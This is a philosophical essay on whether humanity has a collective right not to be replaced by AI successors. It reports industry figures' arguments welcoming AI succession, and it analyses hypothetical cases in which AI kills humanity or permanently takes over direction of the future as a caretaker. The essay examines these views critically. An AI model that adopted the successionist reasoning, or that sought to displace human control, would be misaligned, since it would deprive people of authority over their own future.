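# Does humanity have a collective right not to be replaced by AI successors?

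## The claim that humanity has a right not to be replaced

The claim that humanity has a right not to be replaced by artificial intelligence concerns what humans are owed as a group. Its defenders hold that replacing humanity with AI systems would wrong humanity as a whole, even if every person kept all their individual rights. The claim draws on moral philosophy and on the theory of group rights, which political philosophers and lawyers developed mainly for nations and minorities. It is a further question whether the human species could be a group of that kind.

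An AI successor is an artificial agent, or a population of such agents, that would take humanity's place as the main influence on the future. Replacement could mean that humanity ceases to exist, or that it survives but no longer directs its own future. Successionism is the view that replacement by worthy AI successors would be acceptable or good.

### Who welcomes succession

The idea of machines as humanity's descendants is older than the present generation of AI. In 1987 the roboticist Hans Moravec foresaw machines in which people could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) places his words near the start of the technology industry's interest in life after biology. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 2025, also compared AIs to children. He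 asked David A. Price of the Wall Street Journal whether a parent would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. When asked whether he would be at peace if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton replied that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* recounts the exchange. Price calls people who think this way "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

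Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has given the view the slogan "worthy successor", meaning an AI so far beyond human beings that they would want it to take their place. In the notes to *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he writes of intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended, and she reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the guests included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella argued there, roughly, that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity, which carries it at present as a torch carries a flame, may not be its best carrier. If AI could take consciousness much further, and have experiences of a value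 that people cannot imagine, he thought people should let it. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that humans need not survive at all. His reasoning was that the human spirit would in some sense live on because AI systems had learned from human writing.

Others have attacked the preference for humans directly. Vox recounts that in 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk would not accept that digital minds should take over. The word comes from animal ethics, where it means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

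Musk's own words have since changed. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. (A boot loader is a small program that starts up a computer, loads the main software and then has nothing more to do.) Ginevra Davis's *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine on the same theme, opens with this remark. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) presented this as a recasting of the old warning, and noted that Musk still spoke of AI's risks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took him to be ready to replace humans with machines, and *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces that reaction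 beside the post. Musk's sentence can be read more mildly. He did not write that humans would be gone or no longer in charge, and a species could count the spread of superintelligence as a success without counting its own disappearance as one. Still, the metaphor suggests that humans exist for the sake of superintelligence, since a boot loader exists only for the sake of what it loads.

Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of the industry, thinks the word "successionism" is too narrow. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that people who meet only this label will overlook those in Silicon Valley who reject AI successionism and want to transform human beings, not discard them. These people hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers, so that whatever comes next is an extension of themselves. Successionists accept the displacement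 of humans by wholly new AI systems. Torres counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who want to transform humans, because Altman has argued that people will survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with it. The investor Peter Thiel seems to belong in this group too. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) relates that when the columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated for some time, said yes, and then called for a technological remaking of the whole human being.

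This difference affects what a right against replacement could cover. If every human being freely chose a gradual transformation, AI probably would not have replaced anyone, since the future would still belong to people and their descendants in an altered form. If a few transformed themselves and then took charge of everyone else, most of humanity would lose its say to former humans. A biologist at the New York gathering expected something like this, telling Samuel that only a select group would make the transition. Torres doubts that ordinary humans would last long in such a world, because they would be useless to their superiors and would use up resources. This prediction assumes that posthumans would keep alive only what was useful to them. Humans have a poor record with other species but still maintain nature reserves, so posthumans might also preserve beings they had no use for.

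It is hard to know how many people are successionists. Samuel writes that the view is not a fringe one, and the guest list does show that some people close to the technology are willing to listen to it. But when one guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, said that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella himself told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Teslo (2026), writing from San Francisco in *Handing over humanity*, judged successionism to be neither popular nor common there, but found support for handover alarmingly common. Handover is a deliberate transfer of final control over humanity's future to AI, with humans surviving, and AI writers began to dispute it openly in the autumn of 2026.

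Critics of these views often appeal to rights and consent. Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, writes that living humans "have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions" for all the humans who might come later. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would have to come about mainly through force or trickery. In his view, successionists seldom address who may decide or what should happen if people disagree. Most of the essay is about why successionism spreads rather than who has the right to decide. Kulveit thinks it relieves a tension in people who build a technology they know to be dangerous, by casting them as heroes. One reader fairly objected that somebody could write much the same essay about the worry over AI safety. Kulveit grants that explaining why a belief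 spreads doesn't settle whether it is true.

### Being bad and wronging someone

If humanity has a right not to be replaced, then replacement would wrong humanity as well as being bad. An asteroid that ended human life tomorrow would be a catastrophe, but it would wrong nobody, because no one would have failed in a duty to humanity. An act can also wrong someone without leaving him worse off. Suppose a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, repairs the brakes and returns it with a full tank. He has wronged his neighbour, even though the neighbour may be better off. The neighbour, unlike a passer-by, is entitled to complain or forgive, and if he had agreed beforehand, there would have been no wrong.

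Faggella's argument is entirely about value: if a better carrier of consciousness replaces a worse one, the universe contains more good. An opponent who replies that humanity is more valuable than Faggella supposes is still arguing about value, and will have to concede if the successors turn out to be good enough. An appeal to a right does not depend on that comparison, at least initially. My car does not become someone else's because they drive better than I do. Samuel comes close to this point in replying that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". But this is also a claim about value. Many things are valuable to people who have no right to them, so something more is needed to place the people who build AI successors, or the successors themselves, under a duty.

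### Four cases

Several different things might be wrong with replacement, and it helps to have cases in which they come apart.

- **The killing case.** AI successors kill everyone and take over.
- **The childless case.** No one suffers harm or coercion. People freely stop having children, and AI successors inherit the world.
- **The caretaker case.** Humans live long and comfortable lives while AI decides where civilisation goes.
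- **The referendum case.** A large majority of living humans votes for an irreversible handover, and a minority objects.

The killing case is the least useful test of a collective right, because it would violate some eight billion individual rights to life, and one could condemn every murder without mentioning humanity as a group. The childless case has no such victims, because each person does something that he or she is free to do, yet the species ends. The caretaker case resembles the future that Teslo describes, in which people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer, and nobody is hungry or afraid. The referendum case adds consent, but only from some of the people alive on the day of the vote.

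### What kind of right it could be

The word "right" covers several relations between people. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four of them in 1913, and philosophers still use his scheme.

| Kind of right | What the holder has | Where this leaves the other party | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An entitlement that someone else do something, or refrain from it | Under a duty | A lender's right to repayment |
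| Liberty | No duty to refrain from an act | Without a claim that the holder refrain | The right of each of two passers-by to pick up a coin in the street |
| Power | The ability to change someone's rights and duties | Open to having them changed | An owner's right to sell a house |
| Immunity | Protection against having one's rights changed by another | Unable to change them | A citizen's right not to lose citizenship by a minister's order |

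A bare liberty would give humanity very little. People would do no wrong by resisting replacement, but AI developers might be equally free to go ahead, just as two passers-by may each try to be the first to pick up a coin. Anyone who speaks of a right not to be replaced presumably means at least a claim, which gives others a duty not to replace humanity. That claim could still be to more than one thing.

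The right could be a claim to go on existing. The killing case would breach this claim, but the caretaker case would not, since humanity is still alive and well. The childless case is harder, because no one destroys humanity and so no one breaches a claim against destruction. One could strengthen the claim into an entitlement to be kept in existence, but then living people would owe it to humanity to have children they do not want, which is a serious objection to a theory of rights.

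The right could also be a claim to direct the future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that choosing the goals matters as well as achieving them. It also holds that control exists at different levels, so a group may lose control over small matters and keep it over large ones. The reverse happens in the caretaker case. People still choose their friends and their dinners, and may even get nearly everything they would have asked for, but they do not set the goals of their civilisation. A claim to direct the future would give them grounds to complain about this, whereas a claim to be well looked after would not. It would also cover extinction caused by others, because, as Chin and colleagues observe, an entity that no longer exists cannot set goals.

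Humanity may not direct its future even now. Wars, markets and accidents have shaped history at least as much as any common decision, and Chin and colleagues cite a similar objection to talk of losing control, that nobody can lose what they never had. The objection has some force against the claim that humanity is in control, but less against the claim that it has a right to direct its future. A child does not yet run its own life, but an adult who arranged matters so that it never could would take something from it. Chin and colleagues describe what control is and how people lose it, and whether anyone owes it to humanity is a separate question.

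Finally, the right could be an immunity from having one's status changed by others. On this reading, no company, government or AI system could sign away humanity's authority over its own future, and any attempt to do so would be void. Kulveit's remark about extinction-level decisions fits an immunity better than a claim, because he says that living humans lack a certain power, and where one party lacks a power over another, the other has an immunity. An immunity alone would not forbid a takeover by force, since an invader can change who rules without claiming to change who has the right to rule. But it could settle the referendum case. If the majority has no power to give away the share in the future that belongs to the minority or to people not yet born, the AI would rule without authority after the vote, and the objectors could justly take back control if they ever had the chance. If humanity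 does hold that power, some handover might be valid. Kulveit leaves room for one made after long reflection by a humanity much wiser than the present one.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for the right is strongest when it concentrates on the claim to direct the future, because this is the reading that covers the caretaker case. It then runs like this:

1. Some groups hold rights as groups.
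2. Humanity is such a group.
3. Humanity's interest in directing its own future is weighty enough to bind others.
4. Replacement would set that interest back without valid consent, even where no individual's rights are violated.
5. Neither the value nor the claims of the successors override the right.

Therefore replacement would wrong humanity.

A group right, in the first premise, is a right that a group holds as a whole, rather than one that each member holds individually. The usual example is a nation's right to govern itself, since no single citizen has a right to govern the nation. One can accept that such rights exist without accepting the second premise. Nations have governments and courts, and most have some shared sense of who belongs. The world's left-handed people share some interests, but they are hardly a group that holds rights. The question is whether humanity, which has no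 government, is more like a nation or more like left-handed people.

The third premise follows the interest theory, on which someone has a right when an interest of theirs is reason enough to put others under a duty. On the rival will theory, having a right means controlling whether another's duty is enforced or waived, and a will theorist would ask who could exercise that control on behalf of eight billion people. A kind and competent AI caretaker is the hard case for both theories. If AI would run the world better than people do, and everyone would live better as a result, the right holds only if the interest in self-direction has value apart from its results.

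The fourth premise relies heavily on consent, and it is not clear how consent applies in the childless case. Each couple decides about its own family, and nobody decides that humanity should end or is even asked about it. A defender of the right can say that humanity therefore never consented. A sceptic can answer that no one did anything to humanity that required its consent, and that nobody has displaced a species whose members freely choose not to continue it. The sceptic's argument seems stronger, unless somebody brought the choices about, for example by designing AI companions to make human partners and children seem not worth the trouble.

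Successionists mainly dispute the fifth premise. If Page is right, a preference for human rule is a prejudice, and if Faggella is right, the good that successors could bring about is far too great to forgo for that preference. The fifth premise is separate from the third because a right can exist and still be overridden. Firefighters may be justified in breaking down a door to reach a child, even though the owner has a right to the door and may be owed a new one. A successionist could therefore refute the fifth premise and still leave humanity with a right, and with some redress owed to it. Rejecting the first or second premise would leave humanity with no collective right, but there would still be objections to replacement. The killing case would still be mass murder, and even in the caretaker case each person might have an individual complaint about living under a ruler that nobody can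 remove.

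## What individuals' rights already forbid

A collective right adds protection only where individual rights don't already provide it. The table covers the individual rights that replacement seems most likely to violate, in each of the four cases. The rights to life, bodily integrity, family life and political participation come from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. The right to property comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Both documents are addressed to governments, and it is unclear what they would require of an AI company, let alone of an AI. The entries therefore concern moral rights that anyone could violate.

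| Does the case violate the right to … | Killing case | Childless case | Caretaker case | Referendum case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life? | Yes | No | No | No |
| bodily integrity? | Yes | No | Only if AI treats people against their will | Only if AI treats people against their will |
| family life? | Yes | Only if someone manipulates people out of having children | No | No |
| property? | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |
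| political participation? | Yes | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Some philosophers think that extinction in the killing case would be worse than the deaths alone. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes equivalence views, on which the badness of extinction lies entirely in how it comes about, from further-loss views, on which humanity's absence afterwards is also bad. On a further-loss view, killing eight billion people is worse if they are the last eight billion. But this further loss need not wrong anyone, and since killing them is already prohibited, a group right would add no new prohibition.

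In the childless case, ordinary rights even allow the last owners to leave their houses to AI successors, since people may leave their property to whomever they like.

The dispute about property in the caretaker case is really about political power. People keep their homes and savings, but the AI can presumably change the rules of ownership. Elected governments can do that too, but owners' main protection against a bad government is that they can vote it out.

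### A vote that decides nothing

*General Comment 25* (1996) is the clearest guide to what the right to political participation includes. In it, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets the article on public affairs. The Committee holds that where citizens choose representatives, those representatives must "in fact exercise governmental power" and answer to the voters for how they use it. This rules out the crudest kind of caretaker, an AI that lets parliaments go on meeting and voting but ignores them. Every voter could complain that their own right had been violated, without appealing to a collective right of humanity.

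A subtler AI caretaker would leave governments all the powers they have now. People would still elect those who set taxes and run the schools. But the AI would decide which technologies anyone invents, how far civilisation spreads beyond the Earth and what new kinds of mind come into being. No electorate has ever decided such things, so the AI could make the decisions that settle the future without violating anyone's right to vote.

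One can reply that these matters become public affairs once somebody can decide them. Industrialisation was outside voters' control partly because no one was in charge of it, whereas the AI would be in charge. The Committee's account of public affairs is broad and includes international policy. This seems a fair extension of the individual right, but it raises the question of how much each person has lost.

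If AI successors took control of the future from humanity, each person would lose almost no influence. One person's share of control among billions is so small that it could hardly outweigh a cure for somebody else's cancer. Yet the loss of all human control seems enormous. A defender of the collective right can argue that this loss must therefore belong to humanity, since no individual has lost anything of that size.

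The argument depends on measuring influence, which may be the wrong measure. A woman denied the vote in 1900 lost hardly any power over the result of an election, but she still had a serious complaint, because the law put her under the authority of people who did not have to answer to her. Each person under an AI caretaker could make a similar complaint. The comparison is imperfect, because the caretaker would not rank some humans below others, as the law of 1900 ranked women below men. But in both cases a person is subject to a power she has no part in controlling, and she can object to that on her own behalf.

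Individual rights protect objectors surprisingly well even when a referendum approves the handover. The Committee counts a referendum as a way for citizens to take part directly in public affairs, so voting on a handover would itself exercise that right, though for the last time that mattered. The Committee also requires elections at intervals that are not too long, so that a government's authority continues to rest on the will of the electors, and it rejects any reading of these rights that would validate an act aimed at destroying the rights in the Covenant. By that standard, the majority cannot vote away the right of objectors to take part in public affairs, or the right of anyone who votes yes and regrets it ten years later.

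This protection has two gaps. First, the Covenant gives political rights to citizens of particular states, and no one is currently a citizen of the world with a right to vote on its future. Second, if every voter supported the handover, the only people left to object would be those who later changed their minds, children too young to vote, and people not yet born, whose standing to complain is a difficult question.

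### Whether anyone could object

Lists of rights may leave out wrongs that nobody has yet thought to put in a treaty. Contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, offers a more general test. It holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. The person must object on their own behalf, so many people's small complaints do not add up to a large one, and the loss of something valuable counts only if it is also a loss to someone.

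Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to extinction in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause psychological traumas. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two. Someone who never exists cannot reject a principle, and the end of civilisation gives people grounds to reject one only if it harms them.

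Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that nothing in the theory itself prevents people who are never born from having a claim to exist. If they are right, the childless case has a vast number of victims. But these would be individual victims, so their claims would not support a right of humanity as a group. The argument might not help humanity much either, because possible AI persons would presumably have the same claim to exist.

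On Finneron-Burns's account, the killing case is plainly wrong and the childless case is probably permissible. Nobody in the childless case suffers pain or an early death. Some people may be very distressed as the world empties, and under contractualism their distress counts as grounds for objecting. But the only principle that would spare them would require other people to have children, and those people could reasonably reject it.

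Her paper is about extinction and does not cover a future in which humans survive under AI rule, but one can apply its method to that case. A person living under the caretaker could object to having a permanent ruler whom no one can remove. But someone who would die at forty without the caretaker has a strong reason to reject a principle that forbids handover. Contractualists compare such complaints one by one, and the wish for a share in self-government seems unlikely to outweigh an early death. The comparison changes if people could get the same cure by using AI as a tool, because the patient would then not need a ruler. The contractualist verdict on the caretaker therefore depends heavily on the alternatives.

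None of this refutes a group right. Under contractualism only individuals can object, so its results could never reflect a complaint by humanity. The test is still useful because anyone who thinks the childless case wrongs humanity then has to explain how, when no human being has a good enough objection to it.

### Humanity as something to cherish

Johann Frick's *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) gives a reason to regret the childless case that does not depend on there being a victim. Frick argues that we should want humanity to last because it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He contrasts this with wanting humanity to last because we should make the number of happy lives as large as possible. On his view, the right response to final value is to sustain the thing that has it, which does not require making as much of that thing as possible. Someone who loves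 the Great Sphinx, for example, wants it to survive but has no wish for more sphinxes.

Finneron-Burns uses her example of the Sphinx against Frick. In *‘Humanity’*, a later paper, she points out that humans die, so if human beings are what is valuable, we could cherish the existing ones and create no more, and humanity would end. She thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only as long as new trees replace the old. Frick has told her that he does not mean to permit extinction, and he can accept the forest comparison without much damage to his view. But accepting it means that the reason to preserve humanity is in part a reason for somebody to have children. That reason is weaker than a duty, so a couple could acknowledge it and still decide not to have a baby.

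On Frick's account, the end of humanity would give no one a complaint. It would be like a man burning down an ancient forest that nobody owns or visits. He has failed to respond to the forest's value, but he has wronged no one. This objection is stronger than a right in that nobody can waive it, so humanity would be worth preserving even if every living person voted to end it. However, anything that preserves the value would answer the objection.

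Frick thinks humanity is special because of its language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and sense of history. An AI successor might have all of these. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value". They want to keep humanity alive if possible, but conclude that if extinction threatened, people should try to build robots to inherit that value. Believing in humanity's value can thus easily lead to a case for building its successors.

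Finneron-Burns resists this step. She now defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement by AI would end humanity even if machines could do everything humans do. She explains why bodies matter using the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may make no difference to the cosmos whether humans or robots write music, but humans feel a kinship with their own kind. This gives people a reason to prefer human survival, but it does not by itself give anyone else a duty to ensure it. She also observes that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict.

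Frick's argument gives little reason to object to a good caretaker. He wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, and people under one would still make art, study history and argue about right and wrong. To object on his grounds, one would have to show that a species cannot flourish unless it governs itself.

### What later generations do for the living

Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, begins with living people, who can have a complaint. He asks his audience to suppose that they will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He thinks few people would shrug this off just because they would already be dead, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. A cancer researcher, for example, works for a result that may come long after her death and help patients for centuries, and the asteroid would prevent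 both the result and its benefits.

The asteroid kills everyone's loved ones, which might explain the dismay. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than twenty-five years but no one need die early. He still finds it plausible that people in such a world would sink into apathy and despair, and would enjoy even books and good meals less. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in this position would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. By "afterlife" he means the life of other people after one's own death. People would still want relief from severe pain, though, and friendship would probably still matter.

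Scheffler answers the obvious objection, that the last generation would dread a lonely old age with nobody to look after them, by giving them caregiver robots. He thinks it incredible that this would let them face the end of humanity calmly. The robots make his example closely resemble the childless case, except that James's characters cannot have children and the people in the childless case choose not to. If the conjecture is true, it is unclear why people would make that choice. They might care less than Scheffler expects. Or each couple might hope that humanity will continue but leave the child-rearing to others, much as every fishing crew can want the stock to recover and still go on fishing.

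Scheffler concludes from his examples that, in some respects, the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller replies that this reasoning is fallacious. The argument here requires only the weaker claim that living people have a substantial stake in there being later generations.

This does not yet amount to a right. In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler finds the reasons for concern in values and attachments that people already have. As Greaves explains in a review, he groups them as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity, and offers them as an alternative to treating the whole subject as a matter of moral duty. To turn them into a complaint, one has to add that ruining the point of someone's work harms her, which is plausible. If a company painlessly sterilised the whole population, the cancer researcher could object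 to losing the purpose of her career as well as to what the company had done to her body.

But her complaint lasts only as long as she cares. Scheffler says that the attitudes he describes are not universal. Handfield, writing on how the species should end, likewise traces the main reasons for prolonging it to the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Suppose those generations grow up with AI companions, live for the present and have no projects that reach beyond their own deaths. If the end of humanity neither dismays them nor spoils anything they are trying to do, then on Scheffler's account they have little to complain about.

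Scheffler could give a partial answer. Besides the thesis that our attitudes depend on expecting humanity to have a future, he considers the thesis that the value of what we do depends on humanity actually having one. He imagines a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity will go on. Most of us would not think that taking it made our work worthwhile again. So a person could lose something without feeling the loss. But Scheffler argues mainly that we tacitly accept this second thesis, and he allows that it may be false, at least for some activities. Even if true, it would protect only people whose activities depend on a future, and those who had stopped caring about such activities would have nothing at stake.

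The complaint might lapse for a different reason if AI successors took over the work. In the later book, Scheffler holds that people want an unbroken line of descent to go on, in which each generation gives rise to the next. Crocker (2021) doubts that the familiar causal link is so important, and argues that people would and should care about those who come after them even if the connection were a strange one. A mathematician might then be content to leave her unsolved problems to an AI, although the cancer researcher would have no patients left to help. In a footnote, Scheffler says that nonhuman persons might be some consolation, but he doubts that they would seem to us as good as the survival of our own species. Even if he is right about most people, this is again a fact about what they happen to want.

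His examples apply less directly to the caretaker case, because later generations exist there. But he lists political activism and the reform of institutions among the projects that the asteroid would undermine, and a caretaker could make those just as futile while keeping everyone alive. A campaigner who had spent thirty years on a better constitution would have reason to feel cheated, though her grandchildren, who had never known politics, might not understand why.

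### The reductionist's challenge

A reductionist about group rights thinks that talk of a group's rights is only shorthand for talk of its members' rights. For some groups this is obviously true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives the philosopher Peter French's example of people standing at a bus stop. Any rights one ascribed to them as a group would reduce "without remainder" to the rights of each person in the queue. The reductionist suspects that the same is true of humanity.

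The challenge is a dilemma. If the collective right forbids nothing that individual rights allow, it adds nothing and we can drop it. If it does forbid something more, its defender has to show that the extra thing is wrong, and that people who dislike it are not merely sad about it or mistaken. Individual rights already condemn the killing case, a caretaker who takes power by force from elected governments, and a referendum that violates objectors' rights, so these cases cannot help the defender. That leaves the childless case without manipulation, the caretaker who leaves every existing political right in place, and the unanimous handover.

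The defender can point out that the law already recognises both kinds of right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, each citizen's right to vote is separate from the nation's right to self-determination. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly distinguishes taking part in public affairs from a people's right to choose its form of government. But a legal distinction does not prove that there are two wrongs. The Committee's *General comment No. 12* (1984) even gives a reason for self-determination that a reductionist could accept, namely that it is an essential condition for protecting individual rights. If an AI caretaker protected those rights more reliably than any government had, that reason would weaken.

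A shared interest in the human future does not by itself give humanity a group right. *Group rights and shared interests* argues that individual interests alone cannot justify any genuine group right, and that one must first ascribe to the group an interest that cannot be reduced to its members' interests. Many philosophers reject this requirement and think that members can hold a right jointly. On either view, a defender of the collective right must show more than that eight billion people each have a separate complaint.

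One act can wrong two parties. Someone who murders an ambassador wrongs both the ambassador and the country that sent her, even though the murder was already forbidden. The reductionist is therefore wrong to treat every overlap between group and individual rights as a sign that the group right adds nothing. A group right might add a second wrong to the killing case, but we can't tell from that case whether it does.

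Better evidence would be an act that remained wrong after every individual had agreed to it. Suppose each member of a village association privately tells the treasurer that they would not mind losing the village hall. If the treasurer then sells it without calling a meeting, he seems to have wronged the association, although he went against nobody's wishes. A reductionist will say that each member also had a right to a meeting and never gave it up. Perhaps so, but that was a right to a decision by the association, which private conversations could not supply. The unanimous handover might be wrong for the same reason, if people had agreed to it one by one and humanity had never decided as a group. But humanity has no rules about who may give away its future, whereas the association does have rules about who may sell the hall.

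## How a group can hold a right

Philosophers disagree about whether a group with no agreed way of making decisions can hold a right, because they disagree about what it takes to hold one. A village association can vote not to sell its hall. A nation without a state, or the speakers of a minority language, may have no such way of deciding, yet people often say that they have rights too.

Waldron argued in *Taking Group Rights Carefully* (2002) that the idea of a group right involves no contradiction. A community might have interests of its own, and these might matter enough to put other people under duties. But he stressed that this only makes group rights possible. Anyone who claims a right for an actual group still has to show that the group has such interests. Hartney, in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (1991), reports Virginia Held's view that people have "obligations to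 humanity collectively, to bring about its continued existence", and that humanity has a corresponding collective right.

### Rights of members and rights of groups

A right does not belong to a group merely because only its members have it. A student may use the university library because she belongs to the university, but the right is hers, and a librarian who turns her away for no reason wrongs her. Human rights are also, in a sense, rights of membership, since people have them because they are human, but each person holds them separately. So the existence of human rights does not show that humanity as a group has any rights.

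The political philosopher Will Kymlicka uses the term "group-differentiated rights" for rights that a society gives only to a particular group within it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these may or may not be group rights. If an indigenous minority has a right to govern itself, the minority holds that right as a group. But if each member has a right to fish in certain waters, these are individual rights, even though outsiders lack them.

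It can be hard to tell which kind of right someone is using. Newman (2012), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, imagines a member of the Yupik community in Alaska who may fish in a river at certain times simply because he is an Alaskan. He may also have fishing rights that exist because fishing makes the community's life go better. An observer would see him do the same thing in both cases. Judges can also blur the distinction. In 1996 the Chief Justice of Canada described aboriginal rights as rights that only "aboriginal members" of Canadian society hold, which makes them sound individual. Lawyers now usually think the communities hold them.

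A legislature can easily create legal group rights by passing a law. But people who think humanity has a right not to be replaced want to say that a law permitting replacement would be unjust. For that they need a moral right that does not depend on legislation, and moral group rights are much more controversial.

### Groups that can choose

On the will theory, a right-holder must be able to choose whether to hold someone else to a duty. A trade union can do this, for example by releasing an employer from a promise. The people in a bus queue can do it individually but not as a queue. Peter French would call the queue an aggregate and the union a conglomerate. According to Corlett's *The Problem of Collective Moral Rights* (1994), French's conglomerates have procedures for choosing a course of action, their members usually have to meet stricter standards of conduct than other people, and the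 members fill roles that give some of them powers over others. A conglomerate also remains the same one when, for example, a new treasurer takes over. French concluded that conglomerates such as the Gulf Oil Corporation are full moral persons, with rights and responsibilities of their own.

Christian List and Philip Pettit start from a simpler idea of agency. A group is an agent if it has something like beliefs and goals, and can use those beliefs to pursue its goals. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List accepts that even a thermostat can meet these conditions, since it registers a room's temperature and acts to bring it to a target. A moral agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement. List thinks a company can do this if it has suitable procedures.

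List uses a well-known example to show that a group's judgement is distinct from its members' judgements. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes him liable only if he did a certain thing, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
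| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on the three separate questions and then draws the conclusion that follows, it finds the defendant liable, although every judge thinks he is not. The judges could vote directly on liability instead, but then the court's verdict would contradict its answers to the three questions. List explains that a group that decides several connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each and remain consistent. Its judgements must therefore depend partly on its procedure. The court has made a decision that every judge privately disagrees with, whereas the village treasurer's sale of the hall was not the association's decision, even though it went against nobody's private opinion.

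If a collective decision procedure is what makes a group able to choose, a will theorist can test whether a group can hold rights by checking whether it has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Adina Preda holds that only organised groups with such procedures can have rights. The members of an ethnic group may then have individual rights connected with their ethnicity, but the ethnic group has none. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) gives some idea of how much organisation agency requires. The members must go along with the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice they construct, and the group must become able to make commitments and honour them. On this view, a group without rights could acquire some by organising itself.

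Corlett objects that the will theory excludes too much. Babies cannot release anyone from a duty, yet most people think babies have moral rights. If they do, an unorganised group might too. A will theorist can reply that parents choose on a baby's behalf, but it is hard to say who would do this for an unorganised group.

Even an organised group might have only limited rights. List argues that agency makes a group responsible for what it does but does not make it matter for its own sake. He thinks only beings with conscious experience, or the potential for it, matter in that way, and that existing groups almost certainly have no experiences beyond those of their members. A company can still have what he calls derivative rights, which it holds because they are useful to someone who does matter. For example, it may own property because this arrangement serves society. If humanity's right were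 derivative, it would give humanity little protection against a caretaker under whom individuals did well, unless directing the future were itself one of the things that made their lives go well.

### Groups that can fare well or badly

On the interest theory, a group must have interests to hold a right, but it need not be able to choose anything. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose version of the theory is the most widely used, adds that the holder must be capable of having rights and that the interest must be an aspect of the holder's well-being. A group therefore qualifies only if it makes sense to say that it is doing well or badly, and if its well-being matters enough.

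Newman has developed this approach furthest, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He distinguishes sets from collectivities. The people in a lift are a set, so when one gets out, those who remain are a different set. A hockey team is a collectivity because it remains the same team when a player leaves. It is committed to certain values and has a structure that determines who belongs to it. Everything about the team depends on its players, their relations and their beliefs about those relations, but Newman denies that facts about the team are only facts about the individual players.

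Newman's example of a collective interest is a linguistic minority's control of its own schools. He observes that this control directly satisfies few members' personal interests and means more work for many of them. But it helps the community flourish over the long term, and members benefit because the community is part of their lives. He concludes that the interest belongs primarily to the community and only secondarily to its members. Similarly, a strike may harm particular workers, who would rather have their wages that month, but this does not show that the union has no right to strike.

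A sceptic could answer that the members just have a long-term interest that conflicts with a short-term one, like someone who dislikes going to the dentist. This seems right for the members who will later benefit. It is less convincing for an elderly member who does the extra work and will die before the community gains much from it, though she may care what happens to the community after her death.

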